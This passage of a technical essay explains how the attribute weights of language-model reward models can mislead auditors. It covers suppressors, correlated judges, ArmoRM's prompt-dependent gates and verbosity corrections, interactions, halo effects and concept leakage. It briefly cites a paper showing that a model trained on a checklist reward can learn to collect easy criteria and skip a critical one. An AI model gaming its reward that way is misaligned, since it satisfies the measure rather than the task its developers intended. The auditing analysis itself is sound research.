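Standardising puts weights on a common scale, but it gives larger weights to attributes that vary a lot in ordinary data, which makes it a poor guide to an attribute that matters only in rare cases. Suppose a scorer rates harmlessness from 0 to 4, and 99% of responses get a 4 while the other 1% are dangerous and get a 0. The standard deviation is about 0.4. If each point is worth 0.5 in reward, the standardised weight is only 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 that helpfulness had in the earlier toy model. But a dangerous response loses 4 × 0.5 = 2 points of reward, and it would have to be two and a half standard deviations more helpful to make up for that. It would have a 12% chance of winning against a harmless response that was otherwise equal.

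The standardised weight here correctly gives the effect of a typical variation in harmlessness, but typical responses barely differ on it. An auditor who wants to know how harmlessness affects the reward for dangerous responses should multiply the unstandardised weight by the gap between a dangerous score and a normal one.

Correlation between attributes, like rare cases, makes weights hard to estimate. If two scorers measure almost the same thing, the preference data determine the sum of their weights but barely constrain how it is divided between them. In a least-squares fit with two attributes, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 0.9 makes the standard errors 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated scores, and a correlation of 0.99 makes them 7 times as large. The model's predictions can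 still be stable, because an error in one weight offsets an error in the other. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several ways in which different additive models can be equivalent, and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable.

Developers often add a penalty to the fit to stabilize the weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and tends to spread weight evenly over similar attributes. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It sets some weights to exactly zero and may keep only one of several similar attributes. A zero weight under an L1 penalty may therefore mean only that another attribute already supplied the same information.

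With a suppressor, a penalty on the weights can make the table look better and the reward worse. In the verbosity example, fitting the weights to the true quality s by least squares gives 1 and −1. Adding an L2 penalty as large as the variance of the verbosity score changes them to 0.4 and −0.2. The reward is then 0.4s + 0.2d, so length now counts half as much as quality. A strong enough L1 penalty makes the weight on verbosity exactly zero. The table would then suggest that length doesn't affect the reward, but length would count as much as quality, through the helpfulness score.

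Penalties can still help when data are scarce. In the 64-measurement simulation, the L1 penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the true map from 0.44 to 0.65, and the L2 penalty raised it to 0.76, but both were still well below the pattern's correlation. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain that penalizing the weights does not make the pattern comparably simple, because a model with few non-zero weights can extract a signal that is spread over many measurements.

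### Other measures of importance

Because weights are awkward to compare, auditors sometimes rank attributes by their contributions (weight times score) instead. Contributions avoid the problem of units and add up to the reward, but they still have the suppressor problem. When the long, good response is compared with the short, good one, helpfulness contributes +1 to the gap in reward and verbosity contributes −1. A reader might conclude that the long response was more helpful but lost its advantage by being wordy, although the two have the same quality.

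Permutation importance measures how much worse the model predicts after someone shuffles one attribute's scores among the responses. Shapley shares divide up the explained variance, the proportion of variation in the target that the model accounts for. To compute an attribute's share, one adds the attributes to the model in every possible order and averages how much the explained variance rises when that attribute joins. Here is what the measures give in the verbosity example, with quality s as the target:

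| Measure | Helpfulness score | Verbosity score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Standardised weight | 1.41 | −1 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Shapley share, refitting the model for each set of attributes | 75% | 25% |
| Standardised weight × correlation with the target, full model only | 100% | 0% |

Measured by shuffling, verbosity is half as important as helpfulness. The Shapley calculation gives verbosity a quarter of the explained variance, because helpfulness alone explains 50%, verbosity alone explains nothing, and the two together explain everything. Only the measures in the third and last rows give verbosity zero.

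*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general two-attribute case and finds the same division between methods. Permutation importance gives the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the two attributes share noise. Shapley shares do so when the analyst refits the model for each set of attributes, but not when every figure comes from the full model. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining single predictions, also give it a nonzero score. The methods that give it zero all account for how the inputs vary together in the data.

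A common check on an importance ranking is to remove the top attributes and see whether the model gets worse. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that this check can't expose a suppressor, because removing a suppressor also makes the model worse. Shuffling an attribute's scores also creates combinations that no real text would produce, such as a helpfulness score inflated by a very long answer paired with the verbosity score of a one-line answer.

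### Ten judges and a low rank for harmlessness

These difficulties can affect a conclusion about safety, as a study by Sprejer and colleagues shows. They combined the scores of ten language-model judges. Their readable model was additive, with a smooth curve, or spline, for each judge. They used 2,000 prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public data set. Each judge scored every response from 0 to 4, and one of the 14 simulated characters, drawn at random, supplied the score to be predicted. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

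Sprejer and colleagues' ranking by one minus the p-value put honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth last. They call the low rank of harmlessness concerning for safety-critical applications and suggest that the ranking could help developers remove redundant judges.

The earlier objection to p-values is serious at this sample size. With about 1,600 training examples, a judge that accounted for just 1% of the variance left over by the other nine would score above 0.9999 in a simple linear test, so a judge with a far larger effect could score hardly any higher. A judge with no effect would be equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1.

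A reward model can penalize harmful responses heavily even when harmlessness gets a low score. Each p-value comes from a test of whether one judge's score adds anything once the other nine are in the model, and the judges' instructions overlap. The truthfulness judge gives its lowest marks to, among other things, unsafe medical or legal misinformation that could cause harm, and the harmlessness judge gives its lowest marks to dangerous medical or legal advice. A response that recommends a harmful treatment could therefore lose most of its reward through truthfulness, leaving little for harmlessness to add. If the harmlessness judge were then removed as redundant, the model would still penalize harmful responses that are also false, but it would let through accurate instructions for making a weapon.

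Rarity could have the same effect. If 1% of the responses were dangerous, the training set would contain about 16 of them, too few to estimate the low end of the curve accurately. The p-value could then be high and the importance low, even if those 16 responses lost a lot of reward. A more informative test would compare the rewards of harmful and harmless responses that are otherwise alike.

Sprejer and colleagues checked their ranking by refitting the additive model 20 times, varying the strength of the smoothing by up to 20% and the number of spline pieces by up to two. They got nearly the same order each time, which they take as a sign that the model captures consistent patterns in human preferences. The refits show that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact settings. But the overlap between judges, the use of p-values and the simulated characters stayed the same throughout, so the refits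 don't show whether the ranking depends on those.

Repeating the study with fresh responses would not identify a suppressor either, because a suppressor's weight is not due to chance. In Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues' simulation, the large weights on the signal-free corner were highly stable over 100 separately generated data sets and would have passed a test of statistical significance. In the verbosity example, the weight of −1 is the correct solution to the fitting problem, so more data only makes the estimate more certain.

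An earlier version of the study, which used 10,000 responses and eight characters, has better evidence on harmlessness. Faustino, one of the researchers, describes it in a blog post that plots how the predicted score changes as one judge's score goes from 0 to 4. The curves rise steadily for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style, but are flat or wavy for harmlessness, privacy and bias. Unlike p-values, these plots show the size of an effect, but they hold the other nine scores fixed. The three safety judges may well overlap, so each could appear to have little effect even if the three together made a large difference. Waves are also what one would expect from a curve fitted to very few low scores.

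The published study also reports an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.544 for "learned linear baselines", against 0.575 for the additive model. According to the paper's description, the linear regressions had a single input, either the plain average of the ten judges or the score of the best single judge. The study therefore does not directly compare a linear model with ten weights to an additive model with ten curves, and the gap of about 3 percentage points does not measure how much curves improve on straight lines.

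The paper doesn't specify which of the two inputs gave 0.544. It was probably the average, which had reached 0.498 before refitting, compared with 0.353 for the best single judge. If so, treating all ten judges as equally important explains nearly as much as learning a separate curve for each. If it was the single judge, the other nine together add about 3 points. Either way, the judges' scores overlap heavily, so the data provide little evidence of how much each judge matters on its own.

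## What if the weights change with the prompt, or the score is not a weighted sum?

A developer may want safety to count for more when a user asks about explosives than when a user asks for help with algebra, but a single weight table applies the same weights to every prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang and colleagues released in 2024, uses a neural network to set the weights for each prompt. An auditor can still print the weights, but each prompt has its own table.

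### How ArmoRM computes a reward

Wang and colleagues started from a Llama-3 8B reward model that gave a single score. They removed its last layer and froze the rest, so their later training did not change how it processes text. For any prompt and response, the frozen network produces a long list of internal numbers at the last token.

Wang and colleagues then fitted 19 linear outputs, called heads, to these numbers. Each head predicts one rating, such as helpfulness, correctness or the readability of code. They took the training ratings from eight data sets and rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. Because each data set rates only some attributes, the fit skips the missing ratings. They kept separate heads for similar attributes from different data sets. For example, one helpfulness head was trained on ratings from about 200 human annotators in the United States and another on ratings from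 GPT-4, so an auditor of helpfulness has to consider both.

The weights come from a gating network, which takes as input the frozen network's activations at the end of the prompt, before the response begins. It outputs 19 non-negative numbers, called gates, that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss while keeping the heads fixed.

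Two responses to the same prompt always get the same gates, so an auditor can still divide the difference between their scores exactly by attribute, as with a fixed table. But the auditor can't read why a prompt gets particular gates, because the gating network has about 6 million parameters, compared with 19 in a fixed table for 19 attributes.

To measure what the gates add, Wang and colleagues also fitted one fixed set of weights to the same heads. They tested both versions on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The last column shows the single-score model they started from.

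| RewardBench category | Fixed weights | Prompt-dependent gates | Single-score model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 62.3 | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 92.5 | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 75.3 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 84.9 | 89.0 | 83.6 |

Using a single table of weights instead of gates lowers the score by 4.1 points overall and by 14.5 on the harder chat pairs. The fixed version still scores slightly higher overall than the opaque model underneath it. Wang and colleagues argue for gates partly because they think safety should count for more on risky prompts, but gates raise the safety score by only 2 points.

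### What an average of the gates hides

Averaging ArmoRM's gates over many prompts can hide an attribute that matters a lot on only a few of them. Suppose that one prompt in ten is dangerous. On those prompts the gates are 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, and on all others they are 0 and 1. The averages are 0.09 for safety and 0.91 for helpfulness, which suggests that safety hardly matters.

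Suppose a dangerous prompt gets two responses, a refusal that scores 1 on safety and 0.1 on helpfulness, and instructions that score 0 on safety and 1 on helpfulness. With the actual gates, the refusal gets a total score of 0.91 and the instructions get 0.10. With the averaged gates, the totals are 0.18 and 0.91, so the averaged gates predict the wrong winner.

The average fails because the safety gate is high on exactly those prompts where responses differ in safety. If g is a gate and Δr the gap between two responses on that attribute, the average contribution to the lead is

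E[g Δr] = E[g] E[Δr] + Cov(g, Δr).

If the safety gap is 1 on dangerous prompts and 0 elsewhere, the average contribution is 0.09. Multiplying the average gate by the average gap gives 0.009, which is ten times too small.

An average can also hide rare failures. If the safety gate dropped to zero whenever a dangerous request was written as a short story, and such requests were rare, the average would barely change. Listing the gates by type of prompt is more informative, especially if the auditor also reports the lowest safety gate among prompts known to be dangerous. The list still covers only the prompts that someone thought to try.

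### The verbosity weight that the gates don't show

Gates can't be negative, so the gating network has no direct way to penalise an attribute. Wang and colleagues found that most of their attribute scores correlated strongly with verbosity, which meant that any mixture of non-negative weights would favour wordy responses. They therefore corrected every score before applying the gates:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbose.

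Here λ_i is the size of the correction for attribute i, not an attribute weight as in earlier formulas. Wang and colleagues chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. Putting the corrected scores into the reward gives

R = Σ g_i r_i′ = Σ g_i r_i − (Σ g_i λ_i) r_verbose.

The effective weight on verbosity, meaning the coefficient that multiplies the original verbosity score, is therefore

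g_verbose − Σ g_i λ_i.

For every other attribute, the effective weight is just the gate. Some invented numbers show how far apart a gate and an effective weight can be:

| Attribute | Gate | Correction λ | Gate × correction | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| correctness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| verbosity | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.65 = −0.45 |

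An auditor who printed the gates would report a weight of +0.2 on verbosity, but the weight actually applied to the verbosity score is −0.45. Verbosity's own correction is 1 because the corrected score can be uncorrelated with verbosity only if it is zero. The verbosity gate therefore multiplies zero, and its only effect is to leave less weight for the other gates, which shrinks the differences in reward between responses to that prompt.

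The weight of −0.45 also doesn't mean that this model penalizes long responses overall. The correction deliberately builds in a suppressor, like the verbosity score in the earlier example. Suppose an edit raises the verbosity score by 1 and, as the corrections assume, raises helpfulness by 0.6 and correctness by 0.5. The reward gains 0.30 from helpfulness and 0.15 from correctness and loses 0.45 from verbosity, so the total effect is 0.

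The released model follows the same formula. In its model card, Wang and colleagues multiply the gates by a matrix of corrections to get the final coefficients. In their sample code, weighting the uncorrected scores by these coefficients reproduces the reward to within 0.001. For a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful", the three largest coefficients are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The negative coefficient must come from the correction. The prompt has nothing to do with code, so the large coefficient for code complexity is a reason to doubt that this head measures code complexity.

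The correction removes the correlation between score and verbosity only on its reference data. If it used ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, λ_i would be the average rise in score i per unit of verbosity. Suppose that rise is 0.6 for helpfulness on UltraFeedback but only 0.2 on mathematics problems, where extra words add little. On those problems, corrected helpfulness falls by 0.4 per unit of verbosity, so the correction favours short answers. On essay requests, where the rise might be 0.9, it would still favour long answers.

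The gates can reintroduce a correlation with verbosity even on the reference data. Suppose corrected helpfulness rises by 0.3 per unit of verbosity on half the prompts and falls by 0.3 on the other half, so that the overall correlation is zero. If the helpfulness gate is 0.8 on the first half and 0.2 on the second, the contribution of helpfulness rises by 0.24 per unit of verbosity on the first half and falls by 0.06 on the second, an average rise of 0.09. An auditor who wants to know whether ArmoRM favours long responses therefore has to check the final reward on the prompts that matter.

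### When one attribute depends on another

ArmoRM's gating weights depend only on the prompt, so its reward is still a weighted sum on any one prompt. The same increase in clarity therefore raises the score of a false answer as much as that of a true one, whereas a person might give a false answer no credit for being clear.

Suppose a judge gives 0 to any false answer, 1 to a true but unclear answer and 2 to a true and clear one. Half of the answers are true, half are clear, and the two properties are independent. A least-squares linear fit gives truth a weight of 1.5 and clarity a weight of 0.5.

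| Answer | Judge's reward | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| false, unclear | 0 | −0.25 |
| false, clear | 0 | 0.25 |
| true, unclear | 1 | 1.25 |
| true, clear | 2 | 1.75 |

This judge values clarity at 1 when the answer is true and 0 when it is false. This dependence is called an interaction. The weight of 0.5 is an average of the two cases and matches neither. It equals the share of true answers in the data, so if 90% of the answers were true, the weight on clarity would be 0.9, even though the judge's preferences would be the same.

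Averaging can change which answer scores higher. Suppose politeness and detail work like clarity, each adding 1 to a true answer and nothing to a false one. If 90% of answers are true and each of the three qualities appears in half of the answers, the fitted weights are 2.5 for truth and 0.9 for each quality. A false answer with all three qualities then scores 2.7 and beats a true answer with none of them, which scores 2.5, even though the judge would have given them 0 and 1.

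Interactions can also put the weights in a misleading order. Consider a judge who gives 1 to answers that are both true and clear, and 0 to all others. If 90% of answers are true and 30% are clear, the linear fit gives truth a weight of 0.3 and clarity a weight of 0.9. A reader would conclude that clarity matters three times as much, when the judge requires both equally. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that this can happen even with noiseless data, and that a fit can also reverse the order of two criteria that differ in importance. They apply the result to a study in which experts in one of two relevant fields appeared to weigh novelty more heavily than experts in both. They point out that the opposite could be true, because the study inferred importance from linear coefficients.

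A threshold causes a simpler error. Suppose a safety score runs from 0 to 4, and a judge gives 1 to anything scoring at least 3 and 0 to the rest. If the five scores are equally common, a linear fit gives each point a weight of 0.3, but only the step from 2 to 3 changes the judge's output, raising it by 1. Fitting a separate curve to each attribute would reveal the threshold, though in Sprejer and colleagues' study such curves improved only slightly on linear baselines. Separate curves can't represent an interaction between attributes, because each curve depends on only one score.

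### Do people's judgements add up?

Kitch and Shah looked for interactions in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each reviewer scored a paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of 2. Kitch and Shah fitted functions that predict the overall rating from the three scores. They assumed only that a higher score never lowers the rating, and added a penalty that pulled the function towards a weighted sum. They tried different penalty strengths and compared errors on reviews left out of the fit.

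The best strength was zero, and the fully linear version had the largest error of any tried. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two scores were 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4, so no single weight can fit both cases.

A weighted sum might still put the papers in the right order. Suppose reviewers add up the three scores and give a rating that rises faster as the total grows. An extra point would then add more to a strong paper's rating, but papers with higher totals would still get higher ratings. The figures of 0.4 and 1.2 don't rule this out, and part of the difference could come from the scale, because a weak paper's rating can't go below 0. Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences even this kind of transformed sum, with a separate curve for each criterion, misorders a substantial share of pairs. This is a worst-case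 result and doesn't show that reviewers have such preferences.

How much the linear assumption matters depends on what the fit is for. On 332,349 hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, with six criteria, Kitch and Shah's method reduced the error in predicting overall ratings by only 11.6% compared with a linear fit. Most of the remaining error is noise that no function of the criteria could remove. Their method eliminated 69% of the error that a better function could remove. The fitted curves mostly flattened towards the top. For example, raising service from one star to two helped a lot, but raising it from four to five did almost nothing. Kitch and Shah conclude that a linear fit may be good enough for predicting ratings but is less suitable for learning what people care about, which is the aim when someone reads a weight table as an account of preferences.

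*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for weighted sums. The researchers asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each outcome had six figures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. The researchers used about 40 comparisons per person to derive each participant's linear utility, a weighted sum of the six figures, and then tested it on ten new comparisons.

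Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations, along with the earlier answers, to three language models and asked them to predict the new answers. The linear utilities were right 82.3% of the time. The language models could in principle have done better, because they can take thresholds and exceptions into account, but they reached at most 73.1% on their own and 79.2% with the linear utility as a guide.

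This is weaker support for linearity than it may seem. With 13 people and ten comparisons each, the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130. A language model may also fail to use an exception that a participant applies, and the study did not fit an explicit model with interactions. Across all 26 participants, the linear utilities matched 80% of the clear-cut answers, and the misses could come from inconsistent answers or a wrong formula. Zilberstein and colleagues also had a practical reason to assume linearity. They prove that without some assumption about the shape of people's preferences, the number of comparisons needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

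Averaging hides differences here too. The weight on transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, a few participants must have given this objective far more weight than the rest.

Both studies are about human evaluators, not reward models, and neither looked at preferences between chatbot responses. They are evidence about whether a weight table can describe what labellers value, not about whether it describes how the aggregator computes its score. If labellers do use interactions between attributes, a linear reward model will differ from their judgements in predictable cases, such as when it gives a polished but false answer credit for its polish.

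### Rewards with rules built in

Some developers write interactions into the reward to keep good marks on minor criteria from making up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem in rewards that add up a checklist of weighted criteria. If one critical criterion has a weight of 4 and six easy ones have a weight of 1 each, a response that passes only the six easy ones gets 6 points out of 10. A response that passes the critical criterion and one easy one gets 5. A language model trained on this reward can learn to collect the easy points.

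The usual formula divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, then limits the result to between 0 and 1, so it is not perfectly linear even without added rules. A response already at 0 loses nothing by breaking another rule, however large the penalty in the table.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds an explicit threshold. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, and some criteria are marked as essential. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly satisfied. Suppose a response has a weighted sum of 0.8, and one essential criterion has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 0.5. If that score drops to 0.4, the weight table implies a loss of 0.03, but the reward falls from 0.8 to zero.

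Other designs let the effect of one criterion depend on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) graphs which criteria depend on others and uses the graph to adjust each score before adding them up. Li (2025), writing for the project that released ArmoRM, used decision trees to model how language models choose between responses, based on five human ratings of each response. A tree can check correctness first and consider verbosity only if correctness is high enough. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* notes that using a threshold to turn every score into a pass or a fail produces many ties, which give a language model in training no signal about which response is better.

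An auditor can still read a reward that uses any of these rules. A list of essential criteria and a cutoff of 0.5 can be checked by hand if the developer publishes them with the weights. ArmoRM keeps the weighted sum, but a network makes the equivalent decision about when safety should count, and the auditor can only sample that network one prompt at a time.

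## Do the attribute scores measure what their names say?

The weight on honesty shows how the reward depends on the honesty score, so it is informative about honesty only if the score measures honesty. If the scorer gives high honesty scores to responses that only sound confident, the model rewards a confident tone, and an auditor can't detect this by examining the weight.

A score can fail to match its name in three ways. The scorer may miss the attribute, as in that example. It may show a halo effect, where one overall judgement affects all of a response's scores. Or the score may contain leakage, which is information that helps predict the label but doesn't belong to the attribute. Leakage is a particular risk when developers train the scorer and the aggregator together.

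### How a halo distorts the weights

Suppose helpfulness s and honesty t are independent, each with variance 1. The scorer also forms a general impression g of each response, based on its polish. This impression has variance 1, is unrelated to s and t, and raises or lowers both scores, so the aggregator receives s + g and t + g. A least-squares fit gives these weights for three kinds of labeller:

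| What the labellers care about | Weight on helpfulness score | Weight on honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| helpfulness and honesty equally | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| polish only | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first row, honesty gets a negative weight because it acts as a suppressor, removing some of the effect of polish from the helpfulness score. The other two rows are identical, so the weights don't show whether labellers value both attributes or neither.

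The last row holds only if the same thing sways both the labellers and the scorer. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its theory, that errors in the attribute labels correlate positively with errors in the overall preference label, but does not measure this correlation.

Go and colleagues score each attribute in a separate context, so the scorer can't copy one score into the next. But the scorer still reads the same response each time, so polished writing could raise every score. The positive correlations among their scores don't prove that it did, because a good response may be good in several ways.

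More labels from the same scorer would not remove a halo. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) analyses image models that learn from automatically generated labels. Random labelling mistakes can cancel out over many examples, but the model learns consistent ones, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

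Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which usually classify images. These models first predict named properties, called concepts, and then predict a label from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, a model might predict black wings and a curved bill, then use them to predict the species. A reward model with named attributes has the same structure. The attributes are the concepts, the scorer predicts them, and the aggregator is the final layer.

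Developers can train the two parts separately or jointly. Joint training minimises

λ × (error in the attribute scores) + (error in the final label),

where λ here sets how much accurate scores count. If λ is small, a scorer that distorts its scores to improve the final prediction lowers the total error.

Distorted scores can still look accurate. Suppose a jointly trained scorer gives honest responses an honesty score of 0.9 if they are long and 0.7 if they are short, and gives dishonest ones 0.3 and 0.1. Anyone who counts scores above 0.5 as "honest" finds no mistakes. But if the weight on honesty is 5, a long response scores 1 point higher overall than an equally honest short one, even though length is not in the table of weights.

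In a medical example from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in its tumour grade score. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

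They tested for this by replacing every predicted concept with its true value, which should not lower accuracy if the scores measure the attributes they are named after. Two models trained on computer-generated shapes both predicted concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. When given the true concepts, the first still got every label right, but the second's label accuracy fell to about 33%. Their training differed only in λ, which was ten times smaller for the second model.

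### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I(a; b), which is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. For a predicted score r, the true attribute c and the final label y, their main measure is

leakage = max(0, I(r; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If true honesty removes 20% of the uncertainty about which response wins and the honesty score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. A second measure does the same for pairs of attributes, to detect scores that reveal more about each other than the true attributes do. This second measure would pick up a halo too.

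Across eight test settings, the first measure correlated with the accuracy lost after substituting true concepts, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. But because it subtracts one total from another, it can miss cases where a score captures a different attribute instead of the named one. If a confident tone predicts preferences exactly as well as honesty does, an "honesty" score that captures only confidence has zero leakage by this measure.

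*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that would usually catch the swap. It estimates how much the scores reveal about the label beyond what all the true attributes already reveal. To do this, the researchers train one classifier on the true attributes and another on the attributes plus the scores, then compare the uncertainty of their predictions. They tested the measure mostly on simulated data, where some estimates came out negative even though the true value cannot be. Both measures also need the true attributes, which for honesty or helpfulness are themselves somebody's judgement.

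### A readable final layer can cost honest scores

Leakage can also come from the simplicity that makes a weight table attractive. No weighted sum of truth and clarity can match the earlier judge who rewards clarity only in true answers. But a jointly trained scorer can distort the clarity score until a weighted sum works:

| Answer | Judge's reward | Truth score | Learned "clarity" score | Sum |
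|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false, clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true, unclear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| true, clear | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The aggregator now has a weight of 1 on each score and fits perfectly. An auditor would conclude that clarity is always worth one point, but the "clarity" score measures whether an answer is both clear and true. If someone corrected the clarity score of the clear but false answer from 0 to 1, its reward would wrongly rise to 1.

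Parisini and colleagues tested the effect by giving models with a linear final layer either a linear task or a non-linear one. In seven of nine comparisons, the models with the non-linear task leaked more, and training harder on the concepts generally didn't prevent it. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage even more consistently, in 14 of 15 comparisons.

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) tried the reverse and made the final layer more flexible. Their model sorts news articles with photographs into four categories using 195 concepts. They replaced the linear layer with a separate curve for each concept, as in Sprejer and colleagues' additive model. Accuracy stayed at about 98%, while the error in the concept scores fell by 51% and leakage fell by 30%. But separate curves can't represent interactions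 between concepts, so this change would not remove the pressure on the clarity score described above.

They also added a penalty for leakage to the training objective, which reduced leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. Without the penalty, early in training, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, none of which should involve much athletics. With the penalty, those differences had nearly vanished later in training. The model also had low leakage on two text-only data sets. However, the "true" concept values came from an automatic measure of similarity between each article and the concept's name, so a lower error only means closer agreement with that measure.

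### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because a list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and stays separate from the part of the model that changes when someone corrects a concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for predicting the wrong label after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

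The main example is a bird classifier with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. It reached 73% accuracy, against 48% for a model restricted to the named concepts. The two models predicted those concepts about equally well, and the classifier with the unnamed numbers also did better when someone corrected the concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared each model's five largest weights. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that matched between two training runs of the restricted model. When the classifier was trained without the extra training term, only 2.0 matched.

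The premise is plausible for reward models because Wojtowicz and colleagues' named dimensions missed most of the variation between chatbot responses. The bird experiment also shows that a model can use unnamed information and still use its named concepts normally.

An auditor also needs to know what else can raise the reward. In the bird classifier, the 500 unnamed numbers raise accuracy by about 26 percentage points, but an auditor can learn nothing about them from the matching top-five lists. Because these numbers have their own weights, the auditor can still calculate how much they contribute to a prediction. When the extra information is inside the honesty score, the auditor can't calculate its contribution separately because it has no weight of its own.

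Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make models less reliable when the data change, and doesn't try to answer this concern. Reward models regularly face such changes because the language model's responses shift during training.

### Which reward models are exposed?

Go and colleagues score attributes with a prompted language model whose parameters are fixed, so training the aggregator can't change the scores. If a linear aggregator is too simple for the preferences, the design loses accuracy, but the scores stay the same. The scores can still fail to measure the attributes they are named for, or show a halo effect, in which the model's overall impression of a response influences its score on each attribute.

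The closest large test of such scorers used images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three pretrained vision-language models with manual annotations. They measured precision (how many of the properties a model reported were really there) and recall (how many of the properties that were there it reported). These are the results for the best model on each data set:

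| Images | Best model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| celebrity faces | LLaVA | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| computer-generated shapes | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 |

CLIP was best on shapes but worst on birds, so a scorer that passes a test on one kind of input may fail on another. The models tested are small by current standards, and the figures aren't an estimate of how often a current language model misjudges honesty.

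Debole and colleagues also found that scores can contain extra information even when the labels are fixed. One of their models learned concepts from LLaVA's yes-or-no answers about faces, and only afterwards learned to predict gender from those concepts. It scored 0.99 on their leakage measure, which runs from 0 to 1. A labeller's mistakes can correlate with the final label even if nobody trained the labeller to predict it.

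ArmoRM falls between the two designs. Wang and colleagues froze the heads before training the gating network, so the gating network could not distort them. But the heads take their input from a network first trained as a single-score reward model. If honest responses were usually the preferred ones, a head could predict honesty ratings partly from that network's general estimate of what people prefer.

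The *reward-lens* library gives access to each head's weights, so an auditor can check whether two heads use the network's internal numbers in similar ways. That check can't rule out a halo. Suppose one head uses only the first internal number and another uses only the second. If those two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 across responses, the scores do too, even though the heads share no inputs.

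### Good predictions don't validate the scores

A reward model can predict preferences perfectly with meaningless scores. Suppose the network condenses each response to two numbers, a and b, and the correct reward is a + 2b. A developer defines two arbitrary scores, a + b and a − b, and calls them "honesty" and "safety". Then

1.5 × honesty − 0.5 × safety = 1.5(a + b) − 0.5(a − b) = a + 2b,

so the reward is exactly right and the table shows a penalty on safety that means nothing.

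Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If a network's internal numbers vary in only m independent directions, m random combinations of those numbers are normally enough to reconstruct all of them. Their experiments also show that image models with random "concepts" can reach competitive accuracy. In Debole and colleagues' tests on faces, models with automatically labelled concepts predicted gender at least as well as one trained on manual annotations, although their concepts were much less accurate.

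### A reward model built as a concept bottleneck

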